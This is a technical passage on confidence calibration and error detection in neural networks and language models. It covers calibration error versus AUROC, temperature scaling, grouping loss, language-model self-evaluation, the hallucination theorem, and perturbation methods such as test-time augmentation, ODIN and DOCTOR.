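Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 95% confidence each, and 950 of the answers are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0, but no confidence threshold separates the 50 errors from the right answers. A threshold of 0.95 or lower keeps all 1,000 answers, with a retained error of 5%, and a higher threshold withholds every answer. The AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing, because every right answer has the same score as every wrong one.

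Calibration requires these errors. If all 1,000 answers had been right, the model would have been underconfident at 95%, with a calibration error of 0.05. An operator can use the 95% to expect about 50 mistakes in the next thousand answers, which may be enough to decide whether to use the model but doesn't help to decide which answers to check.

Another score could do much better on the same answers. Suppose the model has learned the material behind 900 of the questions and gets all of those right, but gets only half of the other 100 right. A score of 100% for each of the 900 and 50% for each of the other 100 is also perfectly calibrated and also averages 95%.

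| | 95% for every answer | 100% for 900 answers, 50% for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.75 | 100% | 90% |
| Retained error at that threshold | 5% | 0% |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.025 |

The Brier score is the average of $(s - y)^2$, where $s$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It improves when a score becomes better calibrated, and also when a calibrated score separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply. The Brier score can therefore distinguish these two scores, while the calibration error cannot.

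### Temperature scaling

Developers can often repair poor calibration after training with very little effort. Guo and colleagues, whose explanation of overconfident image networks appeared in the previous section, proposed temperature scaling for this purpose. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

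A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence, and a very high one brings it close to $1/K$ for $K$ labels. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples held back from training. Changing $T$ doesn't change which logit is largest, so the network's answers stay the same.

Fitting this one number works well. Guo and colleagues reduced the calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 6.3% to 2.0%. A more flexible method that fits a matrix of parameters overfitted badly and raised the CIFAR-100 network's calibration error to 25.5%.

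For a yes-or-no classifier, temperature scaling cannot improve the ranking of answers at all. Let $d$ be the lead of the chosen answer's logit over the other one. The confidence is then

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

which increases with $d$ at every positive temperature. Answers with leads of 3 and 1 have confidences of 0.95 and 0.73 at $T = 1$, and of 0.82 and 0.62 at $T = 2$. The numbers change but their order does not, and answers that were tied stay tied. The AUROC is therefore exactly the same before and after. An operator who adjusts the threshold to the new scale can choose only from the same combinations of coverage and retained error as before.

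With three or more labels, the order can change, because the confidence depends on the leads over all the other labels. Consider two pictures:

| Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | 0.881 | 0.727 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.909 | 0.691 |

The picture with logits 10, 8 and 0 has one close rival label, and the other picture has two that are further behind. Raising the temperature increases the probability of distant rivals by a larger factor than that of close ones, so the two pictures swap places in the confidence ranking. The swap makes the ranking worse if the network is wrong about the picture with the close rival, and better if it is wrong about the other picture. The developer picks $T$ to lower the log loss, so any gain in discrimination is a side effect.

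Isotonic regression, another common method, replaces each confidence with the value of a step function that never decreases. It can give the same score to answers whose scores differed slightly, but it cannot rank a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one.

### Grouping loss

In the example of the 1,000 answers, the single score of 95% covers answers with very different chances of being right. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) shows how to measure how much this happens in real networks. Its example is a cancer test that gives a group of people a risk of 60%. The test is calibrated if 60% of them have cancer, but it may be that everybody in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, so that no one's risk is 60%.

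To make this precise, let $S$ be the confidence, and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $Q$ be the true chance that the answer to this particular input is right, and $C$ the average of $Q$ over all inputs with the same confidence. A score is calibrated when $C = S$. The expected Brier score then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Q-Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

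The grouping loss is the variance in the true chances of being correct among answers with equal confidence. For the 1,000 answers, the calibration loss is 0. The grouping loss is $0.9 \times (0.95-1)^2 + 0.1 \times (0.95-0.5)^2 = 0.0225$, and the irreducible loss, which comes from the 100 coin tosses, is $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$. The three losses add up to the Brier score of 0.0475 in the table. The score with two levels has the same irreducible loss but no grouping loss.

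Nobody can observe $Q$ directly, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They collect test inputs with similar confidence and train a decision tree to split them into regions, using the network's features just before the output layer. They build the tree on one half of the data and measure accuracy in each region on the other. If images with a confidence of 0.7 split evenly into a region with 60% accuracy and one with 80%, the grouping loss at that level is at least $0.1^2 = 0.01$. They also correct the estimate for chance differences in accuracy between small regions and for the width of the confidence bins.

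They applied this to 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. The test images were 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Most networks had a substantial grouping loss. After isotonic regression, ConvNeXt Tiny was well calibrated on average, yet strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on another. Recalibration hardly affected the grouping loss of any network. A language model that sorted questions by topic had the same problem on five topics missing from its training, but not on the five it had trained on.

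On ordinary ImageNet photographs, by contrast, they found little or no grouping loss. This is reassuring for networks used on familiar data but not conclusive, because the method misses any difference that the tree's regions don't capture. Together, the results suggest that a model recalibrated on familiar data can still be overconfident on large groups of inputs once the data change.

A grouping loss is a flaw in the confidence score, but it leaves room for better error detection, because another signal could distinguish answers that have the same confidence but different chances of being right. If each of the 1,000 answers had a 95% chance of being right, no analysis of the input could show which ones were wrong. When factual questions have settled answers and the model always gives the same reply to each, every $Q$ is either 0 or 1. All of the 0.0475 is then grouping loss, and the 50 errors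 can in principle be found, though perhaps only by someone who already knows the answers.

### Self-evaluation by language models

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models from the AI company Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability each model assigned to each letter. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became much worse.

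Most real questions come without a list of options, so the researchers had the model write an answer, then showed it the question and the answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability of "true", called P(True), as the confidence. P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% without worked examples, but reasonably calibrated with 20 of them. With those examples, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so the model was already ranking its answers about as well without them.

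When the 52-billion-parameter model judged answers taken from multiple-choice tests, it was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Models of every size were also better at judging the answers of small models than those of large ones. A model's own wrong answers may be the hardest for it to detect, since it tends to generate answers that it rates as plausible. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question before asking it to judge one of them improved its judgments of short answers, but helped less with computer programs and mathematical solutions.

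Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before giving any answer, the probability that they could answer a question correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". To create the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question and graded them. They tested how well P(IK) separated questions that the model answered correctly more than half the time from the rest.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four types |
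|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last words of passages | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over to some other tasks, but the results on the missing-words task were little better than chance. Ranking and calibration can also diverge widely. On arithmetic, training on trivia alone gave an excellent AUROC of 0.928 but a Brier score of 0.194, not far below the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would get. Training on all four tasks reduced the Brier score to 0.042.

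A high P(IK) could simply mean that a question is easy for any model. To test this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each model predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, so P(IK) at least partly reflects what the particular model has learned.

### What post-training does to calibration

After chat models learn to predict text, they are trained further in a stage called post-training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4 before and after this stage on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answer options closely matched how often those options were correct. Afterwards, its calibration was significantly worse.

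Reinforcement learning can have this effect because it rewards good answers, not accurate probabilities. Suppose the best available answer to a question has a 70% chance of being right, and the only alternative has a 30% chance. If the model gives the best answer with probability $p$, its expected reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$, whereas the log loss used in pretraining is lowest at $p = 0.7$. A model that maximised the reward would give its best answer to every question with probability 1, whatever the chance of that answer being right, so its probabilities would no longer be calibrated or help distinguish correct answers from errors.

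In practice, the damage seems to be less severe. Kadavath and colleagues also found that a chat model they had trained with human feedback was badly miscalibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests, so the useful differences between probabilities had mostly survived. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature cannot undo, and developers have used much more of it since 2022.

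Models with the same confidence can also differ widely in accuracy. On questions from practice exams for the US medical licence, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. Recalibration would correct GPT-3.5's figure from 0.96 to about 0.55, but it would not show which 45% of those answers were wrong. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes a recalibration method for chat models, warns that better calibration may increase users' trust in answers that can still be wrong.

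### Stated confidence and token probability

The GPT-4 comparison used the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. When a user asks for a percentage instead, the model generates it like any other text. Neither reinforcement learning for correct answers nor ordinary text prediction directly trains that percentage to match the model's own success rate. A model's token probabilities can therefore be well calibrated while its stated percentages are not, or the reverse.

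Token probabilities work best when a single token contains the whole answer, such as a letter or "true" or "false". In a longer answer, they partly measure the choice of words. A stated percentage refers to the claim itself and doesn't require access to the model's internals, which many commercial services don't provide. But it often has less resolution. Kadavath and colleagues tried a version of P(IK) in which the model chose a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They had hoped that worked examples would help it on unfamiliar tasks, but saw no large gains in early experiments and switched to a separate numerical output. With only eleven possible values, many answers also tie, and a model that says 90% for most of its answers is close to the example of the 1,000 answers.

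### Calibration over meanings

A third option is self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that belong to the largest group sharing the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied when this share is calibrated. They sampled 50 answers to each question and counted the model as right if the largest group's answer was right.

Models learn to predict tokens, so it is not obvious why their probabilities should be calibrated over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by considering what would happen if they were not:

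1. Suppose that on all questions where the largest group has a share of 70%, its answer is right only 60% of the time.
2. Multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.643, and rescale all probabilities so that they add up to one. The share falls from 70% to 60%.
3. The expected log loss falls by $0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$ per question.

Some adjustment of this kind will therefore always lower a miscalibrated model's loss. The researchers also proved the reverse, so a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. Pretraining minimises the log loss, so it should find any improvement that is easy to learn, though this last step is a plausible conjecture supported by partial proofs.

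The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing the first token, how its answers will be distributed, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right. This is simple for a question about the capital of France, but in a long calculation the model usually can't tell what result it will reach until it has done the work. The theory therefore predicts that pretrained models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but may not be after reinforcement learning or when they reason in writing.

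More than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and mathematics largely confirmed this. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many chat models were overconfident. To isolate the cause, the researchers compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The pretrained version and one trained further on example conversations were better calibrated than the third, which had also been trained on preferences between answers.

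Less expectedly, written reasoning made pretrained models underconfident on school mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. Chat models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-level ones. The share of samples that give an answer can therefore understate or overstate how likely it is to be right.

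Even the well-calibrated models offer limited protection against confident errors. If answers shared by 95% of samples are right 95% of the time, then one in 20 of those answers is wrong, and drawing more samples will mostly repeat it. The calibration result also holds only on average over a typical set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues note that it need not hold on TruthfulQA, whose questions were chosen because they involve common misconceptions. A model can be calibrated on general trivia as a whole but badly overconfident on the trivia questions that involve misconceptions, which is another case of grouping loss.

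### The theorem that calibrated models must hallucinate

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a result whose title seems to put calibration itself at fault. Like the later result about birthdays in the previous section, the theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. It makes several assumptions:

- The model learns from $n$ independent documents, each of which contains at most one such fact, and all of them are true.
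- False statements outnumber true ones by a factor of at least $e^s$.
- After training, all statements that the model has not seen are equally likely to be true. A version of the theorem relaxes this condition at the cost of a weaker bound.
- The model writes text freely, without a question or other prompt.

Let $M$ be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by $n$. Then, with a probability of at least $1 - \eta$,

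$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta} - \sqrt{\frac{6 \ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

The last two terms are usually tiny. With 100 million documents, a million false statements for every true one, and $\eta = 0.01$, they total less than 0.001. So if half of the documents about lunches contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a perfectly calibrated model will make things up about half the time when it writes about lunches.

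The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is Turing's estimate of how often the next fact will be new. A calibrated model produces new statements at about this rate, but it cannot tell which unseen statements, such as what someone ate for lunch, are true, and almost all of the possible ones are false. The argument does not apply to facts that usually appear several times or to arithmetic, where the model can learn a rule, so mistakes on those have other causes.

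Here, a model is calibrated if the statements it writes with probability $z$ each also have an average probability of $z$ in real text. This definition concerns how often the model writes a statement, whereas calibration usually means that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Kalai and Vempala say the GPT-4 result is consistent with their theory because post-training reduced false statements and also worsened calibration. But they acknowledge that OpenAI measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, which is not the kind of calibration in their theorem.

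The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable for a model that may abstain. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the argument to questions and counts "I don't know" as a valid response. A calibrated model still makes errors here, because it says "I don't know" only about as often as the phrase appears in its training text. But a system that looks up questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" need never give a false answer. This system is not calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it admits ignorance far more often than ordinary text does. It can still be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, if it assigns 100% confidence to the answers it gives and they are all right. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer poorly calibrated confidence scores.

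It also doesn't imply that the false statements will be confident errors. Most are probably guesses that resampling can expose, like the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai.

### Current figures

The latest models are hard to compare on calibration because many evaluations don't report it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) criticise researchers for regularly introducing models and benchmarks without checking whether the confidence scores mean anything. Measuring calibration requires only a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, and they point out that most current benchmarks already provide both.

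The available figures measure different things. Michael and colleagues found a nine-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy, which measures average overconfidence but not how well the stated percentages rank the answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) evaluates the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private questions using the Brier score, which reflects both. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its actual chance of being right.

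A reasonably accurate model can have a worse Brier score than random guessing. On a question with four options, someone who guesses and always states 25% confidence has an expected score of $0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.19$. A model that is right 70% of the time but always states 100% confidence scores 0.30, which is worse. Two models in *ConfidenceBench* did better than the human tester. Larger models and those given more reasoning effort generally scored better, but newer models did not always improve on older ones. With only 200 questions, small differences between models may be due to chance.

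A much harder test is to have a model predict its success on unsolved mathematical problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its probability of proving or disproving each one, which had to be at least 50%. After an audit removed 13, the model tried to resolve the other 87.

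The model's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, which shows that it has some ability to judge which problems it can solve. The AUROC would probably be higher on a broader set, because this one left out the problems that the model considered unlikely to work. However, AUROC averages over all pairs of a resolved and an unresolved conjecture, so it does not measure how often the model failed on the conjectures it was most sure about.

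## How does perturbing an image reveal uncertainty?

The simplest method is to add a little random noise to every pixel of the image and measure how much the network's output changes. For very small noise, one can work out in advance that this change mostly reflects the confidence the network had already computed.

### Small noise and the gradient

Let $f(x)$ be one output of the network for an image $x$, such as the probability of "cat". Add independent noise $\delta_i$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$ to each pixel $i$. If the noise is small enough, the output changes almost linearly:

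$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

The variances of independent terms add up, so

$$\text{Var}[f(x+\delta)] \approx s^2 \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 = s^2\,\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how strongly the output responds to each pixel, so the noise experiment is a slow way to estimate the gradient's length.

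Now take a classifier with two labels, where $z$ is the lead of the cat logit over the other one and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the probability of "cat". The chain rule gives $\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z$, and therefore

$$\text{Var}[p] \approx s^2\,p^2(1-p)^2\,\lVert \nabla z \rVert^2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. If the noise affects the logits of two such images equally strongly, the standard deviation of the output is about 25 times as large for the image at $p = 0.5$ as for the one at $p = 0.99$. A wrong answer at 0.99 has the same small variance as a correct answer at 0.99, unless their values of $\lVert \nabla z \rVert$ differ.

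Counting changed labels instead of measuring variance gives a similar result. If the noise shifts the lead $z$ by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, the label changes only when the shift makes the lead negative.

| Confidence | $p(1-p)$ | Lead $z$ | Label changes, $\sigma = 1$ | Label changes, $\sigma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 20% | 39% |
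| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.20 | 1.4% | 23% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 4.60 | 0.0002% | 6% |

Stronger noise changes some confident predictions, but the order in both columns still matches the order of confidence. Perturbation can improve the ranking only if $\sigma$ also varies, with the logits of wrong answers moving more than those of equally confident right answers. Rotations, crops and other structured changes are more likely to reveal such differences because they test regularities the network should have learned, such as that a cat is still a cat when the camera tilts.

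The factor $p(1-p)$ comes from the logistic function, so it is absent in regression, where a network predicts a quantity such as the distance to each point in a photograph. Such a network often gives no confidence estimate, so its sensitivity provides new information. In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, Mi and colleagues (2022) use sensitivity as a stand-in for uncertainty. They perturb the input or internal values of a trained network, within limits it can tolerate, and measure the variance of its predictions. They report that this matches or beats methods that require special training. However, sensitivity can be a poor guide to error. A network that predicts ten metres for every point has no sensitivity but large errors, while an accurate network should be sensitive at the edge of an object, where the true distance jumps.

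### Test-time augmentation

Developers often enlarge a training set with rotated, flipped or cropped copies of its images, which they call data augmentation. Test-time augmentation applies the same kind of change to an image that the finished network has to judge:

1. Choose transformations that should not affect the right answer, such as flips, small rotations and slight noise.
2. Make $N$ transformed copies of the image and run the network on each.
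3. If the output is a map of the image, undo the transformation on the map so that the pixels line up again.
4. Average the predictions, or take a vote, to get the final answer.
5. Compute the variance or entropy of the $N$ predictions as the uncertainty.

Classification doesn't need the third step, because a rotated cat has the same label. Segmentation needs it because the network labels every pixel. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) uses only the original image, two flips and rotations by 90°, 180° and 270°. These flips and rotations move pixels without blending them, so undoing them introduces no errors. A rotation by 15° requires interpolation between neighbouring pixels, which slightly blurs the result.

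Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, gave the procedure a mathematical basis. They treat the observed image $X$ as one of many possible recordings of an underlying image $X_0$:

$$X = \mathcal{T}_\beta(X_0) + e$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_\beta$ is a flip, rotation and change of scale with parameters $\beta$, and $e$ is noise. The $\beta$ and $e$ of a particular scan are unknown, so the method draws them at random from plausible ranges, reconstructs a possible $X_0$, segments it and transforms the result back. A pixel's final label is its most frequent one over the $N$ runs, and its uncertainty is the entropy of the label frequencies. If 17 of 20 runs label a pixel as brain, the entropy is $-(0.85 \ln 0.85 + 0.15 \ln 0.15) \approx 0.42$, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two labels.

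They tested this on two tasks. In one, the network outlined the brains of fetuses in magnetic resonance images, with 40 patients for training and 16 for testing. Fetuses lie at any angle, so the random rotations covered the full circle. In the other, it outlined brain tumours in three-dimensional scans from 50 test cases. The comparison method was test-time dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and leaves the image alone. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted region and the one drawn by experts, and is 100% when they coincide. These are the scores for one type of network, the U-Net, with 20 runs per image for the fetal brains and 40 for the tumours:

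| Task and training | One prediction | Dropout | Augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal brain, no augmentation in training | 90.26 | 90.38 | 91.64 | 91.88 |
| Fetal brain, with augmentation in training | 91.93 | 92.00 | 92.88 | 92.90 |
| Brain tumour, no augmentation in training | 87.26 | 87.55 | 88.58 | 88.75 |
| Brain tumour, with augmentation in training | 88.43 | 88.52 | 89.41 | 89.60 |

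Augmentation improved the segmentation by about one point in every row, while dropout hardly improved it. In some scans, the network had drawn a region far too large or too small. Dropout marked only the border of these regions as uncertain and assigned low uncertainty to the misdrawn interior, whereas augmentation marked much of the misdrawn region as uncertain. Over all fetal test images, the error rate rose steeply once dropout uncertainty exceeded its lowest values, but rose more gradually with augmentation uncertainty. Wang and colleagues conclude that augmentation leaves fewer confident errors.

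That conclusion is plausible, but they support it with histograms and pictures and report no AUROC. They also compare augmentation only with dropout and with a combination of the two. The probability from a single ordinary prediction may have marked some of the same regions with a twentieth of the computation.

### What kind of uncertainty does augmentation measure?

Wang and colleagues call the spread in the predictions aleatoric uncertainty. They attribute it to the image rather than the model, because the network's parameters stay fixed while the pose and noise vary. But in *VALUES*, a framework for testing uncertainty methods in segmentation, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) argue that augmentation mainly captures epistemic uncertainty.

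Their argument splits the total uncertainty into two parts. Let $p_t$ be the network's probabilities on copy $t$, $\bar{p}$ their average over the copies, and $H$ the entropy. Then

$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_t H(p_t)}_{\text{mean entropy}} + \text{MI}$$

Mutual information (MI) measures how much the network's outputs for the copies differ. If the network was trained with the same augmentations and learned its training set perfectly, it gives identical outputs for all copies of a training image, so MI is zero. If its outputs for the copies of a new image differ, that image must differ from the training data in some way. Adding the image to the training set would teach the network to treat its copies alike, so this uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more training data can remove it.

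It would be natural to expect one of the two arguments to be simply wrong, but they partly concern different quantities. Suppose the network gives these probabilities of "tumour" on two copies of a scan:

| Probabilities | Entropy of average | Mean entropy | MI | Entropy of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0002 | 0.693 |

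Wang and colleagues count labels, as in the last column. In the bottom row, the labels disagree completely although the probabilities are almost the same. This may happen at a blurred border that even experts would draw differently. Counting labels therefore mixes ambiguity in the image with disagreement between copies, while MI largely separates the two.

Their reason for the name is weaker, because they infer the source of the uncertainty from the source of the variation. A tumour keeps its shape when the scan is turned upside down, so a network that had fully learned this would draw the same outline at every angle. If the outline changes, the network has something left to learn. But the argument for epistemic uncertainty also depends on strong assumptions. Real networks don't treat all copies of their training images alike, and some transformations destroy information. If added noise hides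 a faint border, the outlines may differ between copies however much training data the network has had.

Kahl and colleagues tested the distinction on data where they could control both types of uncertainty. One network learned to segment street scenes from a video game and then received photographs of real streets. Others learned to outline lung nodules of one type and then received another type. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be higher on the unfamiliar images. A good measure of aleatoric uncertainty should be higher where experts disagreed about a nodule, or where the researchers had randomly swapped labels in the street scenes. The table gives the results for test-time augmentation:

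| Data | AUROC for unfamiliar images: mean entropy | MI | Correlation with ambiguous labels: mean entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Lung nodules, new texture | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Lung nodules, malignant | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

On the street scenes, disagreement between copies detected unfamiliar images very well and did not follow the ambiguous labels at all. The lung results are less clear because MI also correlated with disagreement among experts, and its advantage on malignant nodules vanished when the researchers scored each scan by its most uncertain small patch (0.86 against 0.87 for mean entropy). The evidence supports Kahl and colleagues' claim about disagreement between copies, but it also shows that the two types of uncertainty are hard to separate in real scans.

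Detecting an unfamiliar image is easier to test than detecting a wrong answer, but it is a different task. Kahl and colleagues found that ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, were almost always the best method for finding poorly segmented images, with augmentation close behind. Augmentation is therefore a reasonable substitute when training several networks would take too much compute.

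### Nudging the image along its gradient

Random changes spread their effect over many directions, most of which hardly affect the output. The gradient gives the direction that affects it most. ODIN, a detector for images unlike the training data, uses this direction to make the network more confident and then checks whether the new confidence exceeds a threshold. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, compute the highest softmax probability $S(x;T)$ at a temperature $T$ and change every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises it:

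$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\bigr)$$

To first order, the nudge raises the score by an amount proportional to the sum of the gradient's absolute values:

$$\log S(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \log S(x;T) \rVert_1$$

Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have a score of 0.60, and the sums are 100 and 20. With $\varepsilon = 0.002$, the scores rise to about 0.73 and 0.62, so a threshold between them now separates the images. Liang and colleagues found larger gradients for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones with the same score. Greater sensitivity therefore suggests a familiar image here, whereas test-time augmentation treats it as a bad sign. The nudge strengthens features that support the network's answer, and a familiar image usually contains more of them.

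ODIN sets the temperature as high as 1,000, far above the values that developers use for calibration. With two labels, the gradient of $\log S$ is $(1-S)\,\nabla z / T$. At $T = 1$ and $S = 0.99$, the factor $1-S$ almost cancels the effect of the nudge, for the same reason that small noise barely moves a confident prediction. At $T = 1{,}000$, $S$ is close to 0.5 for every image, so $1-S$ is nearly constant and the nudge's effect depends mainly on the gradient of the logits. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that the temperature generally helps more than the nudge, and that the resulting score may no longer mean anything as a confidence. With ten labels, for example, every score is close to 0.1.

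Liang and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Without ODIN, 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, which were crops from another collection of photographs, were also accepted. ODIN reduced this to 4.3%. The reduction was smaller for another network design, from 38.9% to 23.4%, and it nearly disappeared when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data. When the network was trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and the other 20 were treated as unfamiliar, the share fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. The researchers also chose the temperature and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, which an operator may not have. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) modifies the method so that choosing $\varepsilon$ requires no unfamiliar data.

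*DOCTOR* (2021) addresses the problem of wrong answers more directly. Its main score starts from the sum of the squared probabilities, $g = \sum_k p_k^2$, which is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the softmax would agree. It rejects an answer when

$$\frac{1-g}{g} > \gamma$$

for a threshold $\gamma$. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give $g = 0.52$ and a ratio of 0.92, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give $g = 0.44$ and a ratio of 1.27. The highest probability is the same in both cases, but DOCTOR also takes into account how the rest is distributed. A second version replaces $1-g$ with the estimated chance of an error, so it ranks answers exactly as ordinary confidence does. When the operator has access to the network's gradients, DOCTOR can first nudge the image along the gradient of its own score, as ODIN does.

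Without the nudge, the score seems to add little to the highest softmax probability. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) compared the two for 14 networks on CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other damage. The AUROC for detecting misclassified images was 0.836 for the score and 0.835 for the probability. For the nudge to help, wrong answers would need different gradients from right answers with the same score. ODIN's success at detecting unfamiliar kinds of images doesn't establish this, since a misclassified CIFAR-10 cat is still a familiar kind of image.

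### When augmentation turns a right answer wrong

All these methods assume that the perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged, or at least that the network can still find it. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) examined how individual answers change when they replaced a single prediction with the average over 30 flipped, cropped and enlarged copies of the image. Averaging raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.4% to 71.0%, but a little over a third of the predicted labels it changed were wrong afterwards.

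The mistakes often arise because a perturbation changes which features stand out. Cropping a picture of a palace can leave mostly its dome, and "dome" is a separate ImageNet label. Both objects are in the original picture, and no amount of training would determine which one the person labelling it had in mind. Enlarging a cat emphasises its fur and makes an Egyptian cat look like a tabby. On a dataset of flowers, crops helped with roses, which have a distinctive petal texture, and hurt with bougainvilleas, because they often cut out the white stamen in the middle. When copies disagree for such reasons, the disagreement is little help in judging whether the original answer was right.

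To reduce the damage, Shanmugam and colleagues learned a weight for each transformation from labelled examples. On ImageNet, the weights excluded the copies enlarged by 10%. For one network on the flower dataset, the weighted average raised accuracy from 90.3% to 92.6%, while a plain average raised it to 90.5%.

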